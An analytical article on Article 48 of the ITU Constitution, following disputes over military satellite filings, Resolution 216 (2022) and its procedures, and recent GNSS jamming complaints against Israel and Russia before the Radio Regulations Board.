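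ITU's *Summary of Decisions of the 77th Meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2018) records that the Board found the Bureau had acted correctly, took note of the third provision of Article 48, and told the Bureau to invite India to respond to the issues Germany had raised. An invitation carries no deadline or penalty, whereas under No. 13.6 a state that does not reply can lose its entry, as South Korea did four months later.

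### India's reply and the July decision

India replied on 22 June 2018, and the ITU posted the letter three days later as *Submission by the Administration of India on the application of Article 48*. Only registered users can read it, so most of what the public can learn about India's reasoning comes from Germany's rebuttal.

India argued that developing countries depend on space communications to build up their telecommunications. Germany agreed but saw no relevance, since Article 48 deals only with military radio installations and does not mention development.

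India next argued that public information should not be the basis for determining how a satellite network is used, especially a network covered by Article 48. Germany agreed in principle, but said this case was based on public statements by Indian government officials, which seemed to describe a use incompatible with the article. Germany said India should explain the inconsistency.

Those officials had talked about three satellites, GSAT-9, GSAT-11 and GSAT-19. India replied that these used frequency bands governed by Appendix 30B, a different part of the Radio Regulations, and were unrelated to the four filings. This was a good answer to the charge of civilian use, which depended on those satellites. But India did not say which satellite, if any, did use the filings, and Germany said the filings' status therefore remained in doubt.

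Lastly, India argued that asking for information about assignments under Article 48 defeats the purpose of invoking it. Germany again agreed in general and repeated that the officials' statements had prompted its questions. It asked the Bureau and the Board to clarify how, and how easily, a state could apply the article, and to identify the networks for which states had invoked it.

When the Board returned to the case in July, Khairov pointed out that India had clearly stated that all the assignments to the four networks served military purposes. Jeanty was not fully convinced and said she was frustrated that the subject's sensitivity kept the Board from dealing with it properly. Hoan suggested that the Bureau help arrange a meeting between the two governments. Bessi doubted that a meeting would achieve much, since India insisted on Article 48. According to the ITU minutes, Ito concluded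 that the article appeared to "transcend all other texts of the Union".

The Board noted that India had reconfirmed the invocation and recognised that it had no mandate to make decisions on Article 48. It reminded all governments applying the article to observe its third provision. India's entries stayed as they were. At the same meeting, the Board had cancelled the American assignments because nobody could document three years of use.

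Germany did not get its list either. Vallet told the members that the Bureau kept an internal database of networks for which states had invoked Article 48, and that it passed on relevant information if another government asked about one. The Board could have ordered publication, but Strelets objected that disclosing every case was not the Board's prerogative, and the Board gave no such order. A government therefore had to suspect a particular network before it could learn of an invocation, and outsiders could not count how often states used the article.

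### The Emirati, Italian and terrestrial cases

Norway brought a case of its own in November 2018. Global IP, described in the minutes as a Norwegian satellite operator, was building a broadband satellite to launch in April 2019 and operate at 18° West. It had assumed that a United Arab Emirates filing half a degree away, YAHSAT-G6-17.5W, would expire without being brought into use. The Emirates had told the ITU in November 2017 that the launch window for its satellite had run from March 2011 to March 2012. Norway cited public sources to show that no such satellite had operated at 17.5° West, but the Bureau would not continue its inquiry because the Emirates had invoked Article 48.

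The Emirates called Norway's requests groundless. Strelets noticed that the Emirates' reply described the network as "governmental", never as military, and mentioned Article 48 only in its title. Under the 2015 decision, government use alone does not qualify for the exemption. According to the ITU minutes, Bessi acknowledged the point about the wording but said the Board's practice was to ask nothing more once a state had invoked Article 48. The Board again found that it had no mandate.

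Norway also drew criticism. Strelets thought it had failed in its duty to coordinate with the Emirates and had gambled on the filing's expiry. Wilson said that Norway had offered no real argument against the use of Article 48 and had only questioned whether the network existed. But the Bureau tries to establish precisely that under No. 13.6. Germany had at least some evidence about the purpose of India's networks, but a state that complains about an empty orbital position will seldom have such evidence, because there is no satellite whose purpose it could investigate.

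Kibe said at the March meeting that Italy, in a relatively recent case, had invoked Article 48 to have the ITU reinstate filings that had already been cancelled. Kibe gave no details and did not say whether Italy succeeded. Italy's request went further than India's, which was to keep existing entries. If it worked, operators could not rely on any cancellation. An operator could plan a satellite for a vacant position and then find that the previous holder had declared its old filing military and regained its place.

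Article 48 has also come up in a dispute about stations on the ground. A state that objects to a neighbour's planned frequency assignments normally has to describe which of its own assignments it wants to protect. In its 2022 report, the Board mentioned concerns that a state had invoked Article 48 to avoid giving those details in response to a coordination request. The Board did not name the countries, but it noted that the potential interference could not be addressed without the details.

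Suppose a country wants to build a transmitter 20 kilometres from a border, and its neighbour objects on behalf of a military receiver. To work out whether the two can coexist, the engineers need to know roughly where the receiver is, which frequencies it listens to and how much unwanted signal it can tolerate. If the neighbour withholds all of this, they cannot work out how far to turn the antenna or lower the power. The country has to abandon the transmitter or build it without knowing whether it will interfere with the receiver. The neighbour has used the coordination procedure to object while refusing to supply the information that the procedure requires.

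Someone asked the Board to write a rule of procedure for such cases. WRC-19 had already referred the wider question to the Plenipotentiary Conference, and the Board decided to wait.

### Hoarding and secrecy

Critics of the practice worry mainly about hoarding. Geostationary positions are scarce, and a filing takes up room even if no satellite is operating under it. A newcomer must coordinate with it and may have to accept lower power or a smaller service area to protect signals that nobody is sending. Khairov pointed out that the neighbouring positions can become unusable too. The time limits on bringing a satellite into use and on suspensions prevent hoarding only if the Bureau can check the dates.

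Fourteen states made the objection more generally in a proposal to WRC-19 (ITU, 2019), asking whether a government should be able to enjoy rights under the Radio Regulations without meeting the corresponding obligations. The problem arises when a state registers its network, claims international recognition for it and then refuses the check on which that recognition depends. A navy that operated a radio outside the ITU system would not raise this problem. In 2022 the Board said that invoking Article 48 solely to stop an investigation was incompatible with both the Constitution and the Radio Regulations.

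There is still a serious case for secrecy. An answer to the Bureau may reveal which frequencies a military satellite uses and when it was out of service, and an adversary could exploit both. Wilson explained that public sources can mislead because a government that runs a system partly for the public and partly for its armed forces may well advertise the public use on a website but would never advertise the military one. Strelets added that a network may serve military purposes for some years and other purposes later. An outsider's evidence of civilian use may therefore be incomplete or out of date.

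The Board's procedures make the problem harder because a defence ministry cannot prove its case to the Board in confidence. In the Chinese case, a letter to the Bureau included two pages of confidential material, which the Bureau withheld from the Board, as the Board's working methods require. A ministry therefore has to release its evidence or invoke Article 48, and many honest governments would choose Article 48.

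The Board has no inspectors and cannot penalise a false statement, so it relies on governments' good faith. Kibe called their sovereignty "sacrosanct". In its report to WRC-19, as the fourteen states quote it, the Board wrote that it must assume an invocation in response to an inquiry was made with "complete honesty". The critics conceded that several states had invoked the article correctly many times without attracting scrutiny. Mistaken suspicion could also cause a working military network to lose its protection.

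But a country can truthfully say that a network is military even if the network is not in use. India could have said this about all four filings even if they had been idle for six years. The argument from secrecy is also weaker here, because a geostationary satellite stays in one place, where other countries can track it. Bureau staff could already tell from public information that 48° East had been empty. Confirming that a satellite was there on a given date would usually reveal little.

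An inquiry limited to that question would have exposed only the most obvious cases of hoarding, because a satellite may sit at the right position and never transmit on the frequencies in the filing. To rule that out, the Bureau would have to ask about particular frequencies, and a defence ministry would have much better reason to refuse to answer.

### The referral by WRC-19

The fourteen states were Germany, Austria, Brazil, Cameroon, Djibouti, France, Luxembourg, Mali, Norway, the Netherlands, Portugal, Sweden, Switzerland and Tunisia. Their proposal of October 2019 went well beyond asking whether a satellite exists. They wanted the Bureau to publish a regular list of the satellite filings to which states had applied Article 48. They also wanted governments to file military and commercial uses separately, so that a filing under Article 48 could never serve commercial customers. For existing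 mixed filings, the Bureau would work with the government to separate the military part and could investigate the rest.

The boldest request was for a deadline for invoking the article, set at two years before a state brought the assignments into use. A state could still invoke it after that, but could not then rely on it to avoid answering an inquiry under No. 13.6. This would have ended the practice Strelets described, of invoking Article 48 only after the Bureau had started asking questions. Finally, the fourteen asked for guidance on what the Bureau should do when another state challenges an invocation. They insisted that none of this would restrict the right to apply the article.

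That last claim was open to dispute. A government that missed the two-year deadline could have replied that Article 48 sets no deadline, and that a WRC had no power to restrict a freedom the Constitution grants. Strelets had made a related point in July 2018, when he said that clarifying Article 48 was the Plenipotentiary Conference's responsibility because the article is part of the Constitution.

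WRC-19, which met in Sharm el-Sheikh from 28 October to 22 November 2019, invited the Plenipotentiary Conference of 2022 to consider how states invoke Article 48 in relation to the Radio Regulations, and to take any action it thought necessary. That conference did not open until 26 September 2022.

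## The 2022 rules on questioning an invocation

The 2022 Plenipotentiary Conference in Bucharest gave the Bureau the right to question a state that has invoked Article 48, and gave the Board the power to decide that the ordinary rules apply after all. The conference did this by resolution, without amending the Constitution, according to the notes to the basic texts from ITU (2023). A state can still withhold information that might harm its defence. A state that loses before the Board can appeal, which suspends the decision for almost four years in the worst case.

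### What the Board and the European states wanted

In its July 2022 report, the Board asked the conference to confirm four points:

1. A state that invokes Article 48 for frequency assignments must use them exclusively for military radio installations.
2. A state cannot invoke the article for assignments that non-military installations use, whether alone or together with military ones.
3. If reliable information suggests that a recorded assignment does not comply with Article 48, the Bureau and the Board can seek clarification and then apply all the relevant rules.
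4. Military assignments enjoy international recognition and protection only if they are in the Master Register, whether or not a state has invoked the article.

The third request mattered most, because it would have ended the practice of treating a state's invocation of Article 48 as final. A government with good evidence that a neighbour's "military" satellite carried commercial television could have taken that evidence to the Bureau, and the Bureau could have acted if the neighbour's answer was inadequate.

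Under the fourth, a state that wants protection for a military station must have it in the register. In the Board's view, "entire freedom" exempts a state from the rules but gives it no claim on anyone else, so a defence ministry cannot rely on it for a right to undisturbed reception.

According to the ITU report, some of the complaints that led to these requests concerned states that had invoked Article 48 to stop the Bureau from checking whether assignments were in use, and others concerned assignments that were not military. The requests dealt thoroughly with the second problem but barely addressed the first, because the Bureau could ask questions only if an assignment seemed not to comply with Article 48. A military satellite that is never launched does not clearly violate any part of the article.

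European governments wanted stricter rules, which they set out in *Clarifications on the invocation of Article 48 of the ITU Constitution* (2022), a draft resolution from the European Conference of Postal and Telecommunications Administrations (CEPT). The draft left the right to invoke the article unrestricted but attached heavier consequences to it. States with dual-use networks would have had to use separate assignments for their military and non-military installations. An assignment used for anything non-military would have lost any international rights that came from the invocation.

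States would also have been unable to revoke an invocation, which might have made a government hesitate to declare a commercially valuable filing military just to escape an inquiry. CEPT wanted WRC-23 to write the details into the Radio Regulations, and it intended the new rules to cover past invocations too.

*Article 48 of the ITU Constitution*, an article on the website of the satellite technology company Kratos, called the Board's third request "the teeth" and predicted that the Board would be able to use commercial tracking to find out what was really in orbit.

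### How Resolution 216 works

Delegates adopted Resolution 216 on 11 October 2022, three days before the conference closed, according to Agerpres' *ITU 2022/ Resolution on military radio frequencies for national defence services* (2022). ITU's *Resolution 216 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2023) contains the full text, which has ten operative paragraphs and covers stations on the ground as well as satellites.

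A state must invoke Article 48 explicitly, as WRC-15 had already decided. A state that invokes it undertakes to use the frequency assignments concerned for military radio installations and to revoke the invocation if that use stops. If a non-military installation uses one of the assignments, all relevant provisions of the Radio Regulations apply to that assignment.

If the Bureau suspects that a state is not keeping to this, it may ask for clarification and must give its reasons. The resolution requires only "possible non-compliant use", a lower threshold than the reliable information the Bureau needs for an ordinary inquiry under No. 13.6. The Board had asked for that higher standard here too. The resolution uses the word "may", although Agerpres reported that the Bureau "will" request clarification when it receives information about misuse. A rival government that sends in evidence therefore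 cannot force the Bureau to act on it.

The state then replies, and the matter ends if the Bureau is satisfied. If the Bureau is not satisfied and the state disagrees with its assessment, the case goes to the Board with the state's reasons. The Board may decide that all relevant regulatory provisions apply to the assignment. This is a change from 2018, when the Board said it had no mandate to make decisions on Article 48.

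Such a decision returns the assignment to the ordinary rules, under which the Bureau can open an inquiry and ask when the satellite was in use. The decision does not itself cancel the assignment. A state that disagrees with the Board may appeal to the next WRC, and the decision "shall remain in abeyance" until that conference rules.

When a state gives its clarification, it does not have to supply information about assignments for military radio installations if doing so might harm its defence installations. The resolution does not specify who judges the harm. In practice the state will, since nobody else knows what the information contains.

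The Board could still insist that the right to withhold covers only assignments for military installations, so a government that leases capacity to a broadcaster cannot use it to hide the lease. If the government denies that there is a lease, the Board has to weigh that denial against the Bureau's evidence, and under the resolution's preamble, states are assumed "by default" to invoke Article 48 with integrity. The text neither forbids nor encourages a ruling against a state that withholds everything.

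The procedure in Resolution 216 also has no deadlines. Under No. 13.6, if a state ignores the Bureau for about five months, its case goes to the Board. Under Resolution 216, a case goes to the Board "based on the clarification provided" and if the state disagrees with the Bureau. A state that never replies has arguably neither provided clarification nor disagreed. The Bureau would probably refer the case anyway, but the state could object that the conditions for referral had not been met.

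It is also unclear whether the Bureau can ask if a satellite is there at all, which was the question in most of the earlier disputes. A state must revoke its invocation if an assignment "is no longer used for military radio installations". An unused assignment is not in military use, so on that reading the Bureau can ask. But the delegates may have been thinking only about what an assignment is used for, since they set out what follows from non-military use and did not mention unused assignments.

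The first reading is closer to the text, though defence ministries would dislike the result. Under it, if a military satellite failed, the government would have to revoke its invocation, tell the Bureau about the gap, and invoke the article again when a replacement arrived.

### The window for revoking old invocations

The information a state must supply when it revokes an invocation depends on two dates.

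| When the state invoked Article 48 | When it revokes | What it must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 October 2022 | Before 20 November 2023 | Not necessarily anything |
| Before 15 October 2022 | After 20 November 2023 | All relevant information, including dates of use |
| On or after 15 October 2022 | At any time | All relevant information, including dates of use |

The first date is the day after the Bucharest conference closed, and the second is the day WRC-23 opened. The conference urged states to use the thirteen months in between to review their old invocations and to withdraw any that no longer matched how they used the frequencies. (A state that revoked an old invocation on 20 November 2023 itself falls under neither rule, since one applies before that day and the other after it.)

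Suppose a government invoked Article 48 in 2016 for an orbital position that had been empty since 2012, and put a commercial satellite there in 2021. If it revoked the invocation in June 2023, it might not have had to explain the nine empty years. The Bureau could still have opened an ordinary inquiry afterwards, but it usually looks back only about three years, so it would have missed most of the gap. If the government revokes in 2026 instead, it has to supply dates that may show the filing should have expired long ago.

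This amnesty encouraged governments to come forward early. Those that missed it now have a good reason never to revoke their invocations, although the resolution obliges them to do so once military use ends.

The Bureau's power to question old invocations that are still in force is less certain. CEPT said expressly that its draft covered them. In the final text, the dates limit only the paragraphs on revocation. The paragraph that lets the Bureau ask questions has no starting date, so it probably covers old invocations too. A state might object that it cannot have undertaken in 2013 an obligation that the ITU first wrote down in 2022. That would be a fair objection to a penalty for past use, but a weak one to a question about its current use of the frequencies.

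### What changed between request and result

The table compares what the Board and CEPT asked for with what the conference adopted.

| | The Board's requests | CEPT's draft | Resolution 216 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military use | Exclusive | Exclusive | The state undertakes military use, without the word "exclusively" |
| Mixed use | Not eligible for Article 48 | Separate assignments required | Ordinary rules apply to a mixed assignment; states are invited to consider separate ones |
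| Who can ask | The Bureau and the Board, on reliable information | The Bureau, by ordinary inquiry into non-military use | The Bureau, on possible misuse, with reasons |
| If the use is not military | All relevant rules apply | Rights from the invocation end | The Board may apply the rules, but an appeal suspends its decision |
| Protection | Only if recorded | Only if recorded | Rights derive from recording (preamble) |
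| Revocation | Not mentioned | Forbidden | Required when military use ends |

The loss of "exclusively" has a limited effect, because if an army and a broadcaster share an assignment, the broadcaster's use brings the whole assignment under the ordinary rules, including the army's traffic. In Agerpres' summary, the rules continue to apply "to non-military radio installations", which would leave the army's share exempt. The adopted text is closer than that to what the Board wanted. The main difference is that the Board would have made a shared assignment ineligible from the start, whereas under the resolution the invocation stands until somebody notices the sharing.

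When civilian customers share the army's frequency assignments, a government can truthfully say that a frequency serves its armed forces, even if it also carries commercial television. If civilian customers had to have separate assignments, commercial television on a "military" frequency would be strong evidence of misuse. CEPT wanted to make separation compulsory, but the conference only invited states to consider it. The proposal may have failed because it would have been inconvenient for governments that let civilian customers use spare capacity on military satellites, though the resolution does not give a reason.

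The preamble addresses the Board's fourth request by recognising that the rights of any assignment derive from its recording and are "conditioned by the provisions of the Radio Regulations". A preamble does not impose duties, but it can guide how the operative paragraphs are read. According to ITU's *Minutes of the 91st Meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2022), the member Beaumier thought this passage might be particularly relevant to some future cases. The passage arguably goes further than the Board had asked, because a state that wants recognition for a military network would have to accept the conditions of that recognition, possibly including the deadlines.

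According to the same minutes, the conference left out a sentence clarifying that invoking Article 48 for recorded assignments does not exempt them from continuing coordination obligations. The delegates dropped it because the requirement "should be obvious". It is not obvious from Article 48, and a defence ministry can now point out that the delegates considered stating the requirement and did not.

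Mario Maniewicz, the Bureau's Director, told the Board that the resolution contained more or less what the Board had sought. That is fair for the power to ask questions, but the Board's report had not asked for decisions to be suspended on appeal or for a right to withhold information. Jeanty, who had represented the Board in Bucharest with its chairman, nevertheless listed both provisions as included at the Board's request. Perhaps the two representatives had agreed to them during the negotiations.

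Resolution 216 also leaves out two of the ideas that the fourteen states had put to WRC-19. It does not require the Bureau to publish a list of invocations, and a state can still wait for an inquiry before it invokes the article.

### How long a decision can stay suspended

Suppose a government invokes Article 48 for a satellite network in June 2023, and a company then offers television capacity on one of the network's frequencies. In September the Bureau asks the government about this, citing the company's price list. In November the government replies that the network serves its armed forces and that it cannot say more. The Bureau is not convinced, and the case goes to the Board. On 5 March 2024 the Board decides that all the relevant rules apply to that frequency assignment.

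The government appeals. WRC-23 closed on 15 December 2023, so the appeal has to wait for WRC-27, which is due to meet in October and November 2027. If that conference rejects the appeal on 5 November 2027, the Board's decision will have had no effect for three years and eight months.

The assignment stays in the register throughout that time. The appeal alone lasts longer than the three-year suspension of use that the ordinary rules allow.

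Rejecting the appeal would not remove the entry either. The Bureau would still have to open an inquiry under No. 13.6 to find out whether the assignment was in use. The government could delay the Board's involvement until the spring of 2028 by ignoring the letters. It might have a new satellite in place by then, and some Board members have been reluctant to cancel an entry that a working satellite depends on.

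The length of the suspension depends mostly on how soon a WRC follows the Board's decision. If the Board had decided the case at the meeting it had planned for 23 to 27 October 2023, WRC-23 could have heard the appeal within two months. The Board plans to meet from 20 to 24 September 2027, according to ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026), and a decision taken that week would also be suspended for less than two months. Since Resolution 216 sets no deadline for replies, a government that receives a question in the summer before a WRC can gain almost four years of suspension by delaying its answer by a few months.

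A government might also try to suspend a decision without pursuing the appeal. The resolution doesn't specify when a state must lodge an appeal, or what happens if the conference runs out of time to decide it. On a literal reading, the decision stays suspended "until WRC decides", however long that takes.

### Franzoso's argument about the suspended period

The resolution does not settle which rules bind the state while the Board's decision is suspended. Franzoso (2023), in *ITU Resolution 216 (2022) Art. 9 and the “Third Way”*, argues that if the WRC rejects the appeal, the state is internationally responsible for breaching its obligations throughout that period.

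Franzoso treats Resolution 216 as part of the Radio Regulations and therefore as binding as a treaty. Franzoso also argues that international courts interpret an organisation's founding treaty partly by looking at how the organisation and its members behave, and that ITU members generally follow even non-binding decisions because they all need a common system. Franzoso concludes that the Board's decisions are part of this shared practice, so its legal conclusions continue to apply during an appeal.

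Franzoso also considers a more traditional view, in which the Board's decisions have less legal force and mainly help the next WRC reach its own. On that view, the law for the period before that WRC remains unsettled, because neither the ITU treaties nor general international law gives a WRC decision retroactive effect. Franzoso finds this too formalistic and proposes a "third way", in which states have implicitly transferred a kind of technical sovereignty over the radio spectrum to the ITU, so the Board's conclusions prevail until a WRC overturns them.

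The first step is doubtful, because the ITU publishes Resolution 216 in its collection of basic texts, separately from the Radio Regulations, and the Board's representatives had reported that WRC-23 did not need to act on it. The resolution might still carry legal weight as an agreement among the member states on how to interpret Article 48. But an interpretation cannot take away a freedom that the Constitution grants, and a state that objects to a ruling will say that the Board has done this.

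The larger difficulty is the word "abeyance". If the Board's conclusions continue to apply during an appeal, holding the decision in abeyance changes nothing, and it is hard to see why the delegates provided for it. An appeal does not seem to suspend a decision automatically in ordinary cases. If it did, the Board would not have needed to delay the Intelsat cancellations in 2018.

The appeal to practice does not help much either. States may well accept the Board's rulings on civil satellites, but until 2022 the Board's practice was not to rule on Article 48.

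The resolution's second paragraph is a better basis for Franzoso's conclusion. Under it, the ordinary rules apply to an assignment if a non-military installation uses it, whether or not anyone has ruled on the matter. In the example above, the rules applied from the day the television service began. The Board only established that this had happened, so the rules still apply while its finding is suspended. When WRC-27 rejects the appeal, it confirms what the state's obligations already were, much as a tax tribunal can rule in 2027 that a company owed tax in 2024.

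On this reasoning, the state would be responsible for breaking the Radio Regulations, for example by running a television service without the required coordination, but not for ignoring the Board. The argument holds for networks with civilian customers, but for idle networks it holds only if the duty to revoke covers unused assignments.

Responsibility may also have few consequences. The ITU cannot impose a penalty, so another state would have to bring a claim through negotiation or arbitration and show what it had lost. A government might be able to show a loss if its operator had redesigned a satellite to protect the disputed network, but would find it harder if the operator had given up on the project early.

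### What has happened since Bucharest

Vassiliev, who headed the Bureau's terrestrial services department, told the Board at its first meeting after the conference that a Lithuanian submission from the Board's 89th meeting remained unresolved. The Board had been waiting for the conference to consider Article 48. The submission may concern the dispute over ground stations that the Board had mentioned in its report without naming the countries.

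If so, Resolution 216 gives little help to the state planning the new transmitters. The Bureau can now ask whether the other side's stations are military, but the resolution lets a state withhold their technical details if disclosing them might harm its defence. The ITU's list of papers for the next Board meeting, in March 2023, includes another Lithuanian submission, which may have concerned a different matter.

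Jeanty told the same meeting that the Board might have to review its working methods, because the resolution recognises a need to keep information about these assignments confidential. New methods could let defence ministries give the Board evidence in private.

The Secretary-General sent the resolution to WRC-23 on 8 November 2023, twelve days before the conference opened. CEPT had wanted the conference to amend the Radio Regulations, but the final resolution did not include that request. Jeanty and Maniewicz both saw this as an advantage because the new procedure could start without another negotiation. The drawback is that the procedure exists only in a resolution, while the rules on ordinary inquiries are part of a treaty.

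There appears to be no public count of invocations, revocations during the amnesty or later, or the Bureau's requests for clarification. The Bureau should at least be able to count the invocations in its internal database. The Board's agendas are a poor substitute for a count because a case reaches the Board only if the state and the Bureau disagree. It is unclear whether the Board has decided any case under the resolution.

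No item on the Board's March 2026 agenda mentions Article 48. But Italy asked for more time to bring its SICRAL-2A and SICRAL-3A networks into use, and Spain asked for the same for SECOMSAT-5-30W. SICRAL and SECOMSAT are the two countries' military satellite communications systems. For these filings, at least, both governments requested extensions under the ordinary rules instead of claiming that the deadlines did not apply to them.

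Resolution 216 also required the Secretary-General to report on its implementation to the next Plenipotentiary Conference, which met in Doha in November 2026. In early December 2026 there was no sign of a public copy of that report or of a revised resolution. Gibson lists space communications among the subjects on which governments agreed in Doha, but that subject covers far more than military stations. The final texts may not be out yet. After the Bucharest conference, the foreword to the ITU's new collection of basic texts was dated January 2023, three months after the conference closed.

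## How military stations treat the radio rules in practice

In peacetime, armed forces mostly plan their radio use within the international rules. The best-documented failures to do so since 2024 involve governments jamming satellite navigation to stop drones and missiles, with interference that spreads into neighbouring countries. In March 2026 Russia linked such interference to Article 48, but the ITU's Radio Regulations Board still urged it to stop.

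### Military bands in peacetime

Governments turn the ITU's Table of Frequency Allocations into national tables, which typically show the bands the armed forces use and those they share with civilians. The American table, for example, lists federal users, including the military, in one column and everyone else in another. A military station that follows its national table will normally follow the international one too, and so meet the part of No. 203 that deals with frequencies.

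The civil and military authorities of NATO members also coordinate through a Joint Civil/Military Frequency Agreement, which lists the bands that forces generally use across NATO's European territory. In a public extract, NATO bases this use on national tables, the Radio Regulations and the "relevant provisions" of the ITU Constitution. Those provisions presumably include Article 48, but the agreement makes little use of the freedom that article grants and works through the same allocations that civilians use.

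NATO calls a band harmonised if its forces have a permanent essential need for it in Europe, or at least an important one. Civilians can use harmonised bands too. The most valuable is 225–400 MHz, which carries air-to-ground, naval and satellite communications, although the forces share 380–385 and 390–395 MHz with the emergency services. NATO's list of harmonised bands leaves out narrow segments around the distress frequencies 2182 kHz and 243 MHz. But a 2023 draft revision would add the maritime band that contains the distress channel at 156.8 MHz, because navies use that range for sonobuoys, floating devices that listen for submarines.

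If the harmonised bands do not meet a military need, a government can find other frequencies nationally. The extract also omits the arrangements for emergencies, crises and war, so it shows only how allies plan for training and routine operations. No public record shows how often their forces depart from the plan.

### Why armed forces keep to the plan

Allied forces need common frequencies to work together. A tanker aircraft from one country cannot easily refuel a fighter from another if their radios share no band.

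Militaries also want protection from interference. Suppose a navy runs a data link in a band reserved for television, without recording it at the ITU. A neighbouring country then opens a properly registered television station on the same frequency, and its signal overwhelms the link. The navy has almost no grounds for complaint, because its link does not follow the Radio Regulations and Article 48 does not oblige the neighbour to accommodate it.

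Competition for spectrum gives defence ministries another reason to use the official tables. NATO notes that military demand often competes with civil demand, and its European members have agreed to get their military uses listed in the common European frequency table. If a ministry's forces use frequencies that appear in no table, the ministry will find it harder to argue against selling those frequencies to a mobile phone company.

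Italy's request about its military SICRAL satellites shows how much a government will disclose to keep an entry in the Master Register. Italy had until 15 September 2027 to bring two networks back into use after its satellites failed early. According to the ITU minutes of March 2026, it told the Board the planned launch months of two replacements and described a small commercial satellite meant to hold the position in the meantime. That satellite launched, but the vehicle carrying it towards geostationary orbit failed. The Board refused to treat the failure as force majeure because the operator had knowingly chosen a vehicle that had never flown in space. It invited Italy to return with better evidence about the delays to the replacements.

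Russia also wants protection from interference. On 18 March 2026, five days before the Board met to discuss interference from Russian territory, Russia complained to the Board about harmful interference to Russian satellite networks. The Board put the complaint on the agenda of its next meeting.

### Israel, Jordan and Egypt

Satellite navigation systems such as GPS are easy to disrupt because their signals are so weak. A GPS signal reaches the ground with a power of about 10⁻¹⁶ watts, and a jammer drowns it out with a stronger signal. If a 100-watt jammer has a clear line of sight to an aircraft 100 kilometres away, its signal arrives about 16,000 times as powerful as the GPS signal. An aircraft at cruising height can be in sight of transmitters up to about 400 kilometres away, so a jammer that protects one city can affect flights over another country. Satellite signals can also be spoofed,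 meaning replaced with false ones, which can make a receiver report the wrong position without warning the pilot.

Jordan complained to the Board in 2024 about interference in the 1559–1610 MHz band, which GPS and similar systems use, from sources west of its borders. Israel replied that it was willing to cooperate and investigate. ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service* collects the decisions in the case. In November 2024 the Board invited Israel to end the interference at once. By March 2025 Egypt had complained too, and Israel said it had found no source in its territory that matched the descriptions. The Board again urged Israel to act and told the Bureau to arrange meetings.

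The three governments met on 10 July 2025. Israel then promised to transmit only to counter an imminent and verifiable threat to human life or critical national infrastructure, and for no more than 15 minutes at a time. In November the Board noted that it had received no further complaints. It thanked Israel for its work and said that cooperation from Jordan and Egypt had helped resolve the case.

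This is the Board's clearest success with jamming. It's unclear how much the ITU contributed, since Israel may also have had less need to jam. But the undertaking shows that a state can limit defensive jamming without giving it up, which is relevant to what No. 203 requires.

### Russia and the Baltic states

Estonia asked for its complaint to go to the Board in November 2024. Its letter, *Harmful interferences to GNSS system* (2024), mentions reports from ships in the Gulf of Finland and measurements that placed the source in Russia. Russia acknowledged the complaints but gave no substantive answer. It did not acknowledge Lithuania's complaints, according to a joint letter by the three Baltic states in the document register of Tarbijakaitse ja Tehnilise Järelevalve Amet, Estonia's technical regulator.

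By July 2025 Finland had joined the complaints, and both Finland and Lithuania were also reporting interference to mobile phone networks. The Board recorded that Russia was deliberately interfering with satellite navigation to protect its own infrastructure. It urged Russia to stop, as it had in March and would again in November.

The Baltic states told the Board's March 2026 meeting that the interference had become stronger and more widespread. They said it occurred daily and now affected receivers at low altitude and on the ground as well as aircraft high up. In some areas, spoofing made up half of the interference. The ITU minutes also describe an online meeting between Russia and Lithuania on 12 March, which the Bureau attended. Lithuania placed the source of the interference in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland.

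Russia denied any intention to disrupt its neighbours' services. It said it had to protect nuclear power stations and other infrastructure from threats that relied on satellite navigation. It also said that military installations operating under Article 48 might be causing the interference despite measures to limit their effects. A separate authority decided the power and duration of the signals, so any improvement would need three to six months of talks between ministries. Lithuania answered that No. 203 did not release governments from the duty to prevent harmful interference.

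Russia relied on Article 48 less formally than India and the United Arab Emirates, which had invoked it to stop inquiries about their satellites. Russia said only that exempt installations "might" be responsible, and the minutes record no particular stations or frequency assignments to which it applied the article. The procedure in Resolution 216 is therefore hard to use, because under it the Bureau questions a state about the assignments for which it has invoked the article, and a jammer may not appear in any ITU record.

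The Board's decision strongly urged Russia to comply with Articles 45 and 47 of the Constitution and several provisions of the Radio Regulations, and to resolve the interference immediately. The Board did not discuss whether Russia's argument was correct, and its decision did not mention Article 48. The Board had cited the same provisions in July 2025, before its decisions recorded Russia's argument, so it may have been repeating its earlier position rather than rejecting that argument.

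The Board met again from 29 June to 3 July 2026 (ITU, *Summary of Decisions of 102nd Meeting of the RRB*, 2026) and received another report from the Bureau on satellite navigation. The three to six months that Russia had asked for ended in September, but the interference continued into the autumn. BlackSeaNews' *Від Балтійського до Чорного моря* (2026) describes a map for 3 November, based on flight-tracking data, that shows large-scale GPS disruption along almost all of NATO's eastern border.

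Goward (2026) reports in *Russia Has Been Jamming GPS from Space Since 2019* that researchers at the University of Texas and Stanford traced a powerful source of GPS disruption to Russian satellites. A satellite in view of many countries cannot limit its interference to a border region the way a ground transmitter might.

### Broadcasting cases

The agenda in ITU's *Minutes of the 96th Meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2024) lists complaints from Luxembourg, Sweden, France and the Netherlands about harmful interference to their satellite networks, and one from Ukraine about its television broadcasts. Russia responded to several of them in a single late document.

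The satellite interference had eased somewhat by March 2026. France reported no harmful interference since March 2025, and Luxembourg said in January 2026 that the interference to its satellites had ended. Luxembourg wanted Russia to name a contact for future cases, but Russia had not yet replied to the Bureau. Russia and Sweden had already named contacts. Sweden called this channel effective, although interference to its Astra 4A satellite continued.

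Britain complained of interference to BBC shortwave broadcasts, most recently on 15,295 kHz, and said its measurements placed the source in China. China replied that its own monitoring had detected only the BBC, and it asked for more technical details.

The March 2026 minutes do not mention Article 48 in any of these broadcasting complaints or identify the transmitters as military or civilian. The Board's decisions on satellite navigation do not record Israel relying on the article either. Accused governments more often denied that they were the source, promised to investigate or did not answer. A government that invoked the article in such a case would come close to admitting that it caused the interference, because it would be saying that its exempt military stations may be responsible.

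### Whether Article 48 permits jamming

A government can argue that No. 202 permits jamming because it gives states "entire freedom" over their military radio installations. An army's jammer is such an installation, and Article 48 makes no exception for jammers. No. 203 does require measures against harmful interference, but only so far as possible, and a jammer works by causing interference. States also treat jamming as a normal military activity. One purpose of NATO's harmonised bands is training in electronic warfare, which includes efforts to deny an opponent the use of the spectrum.

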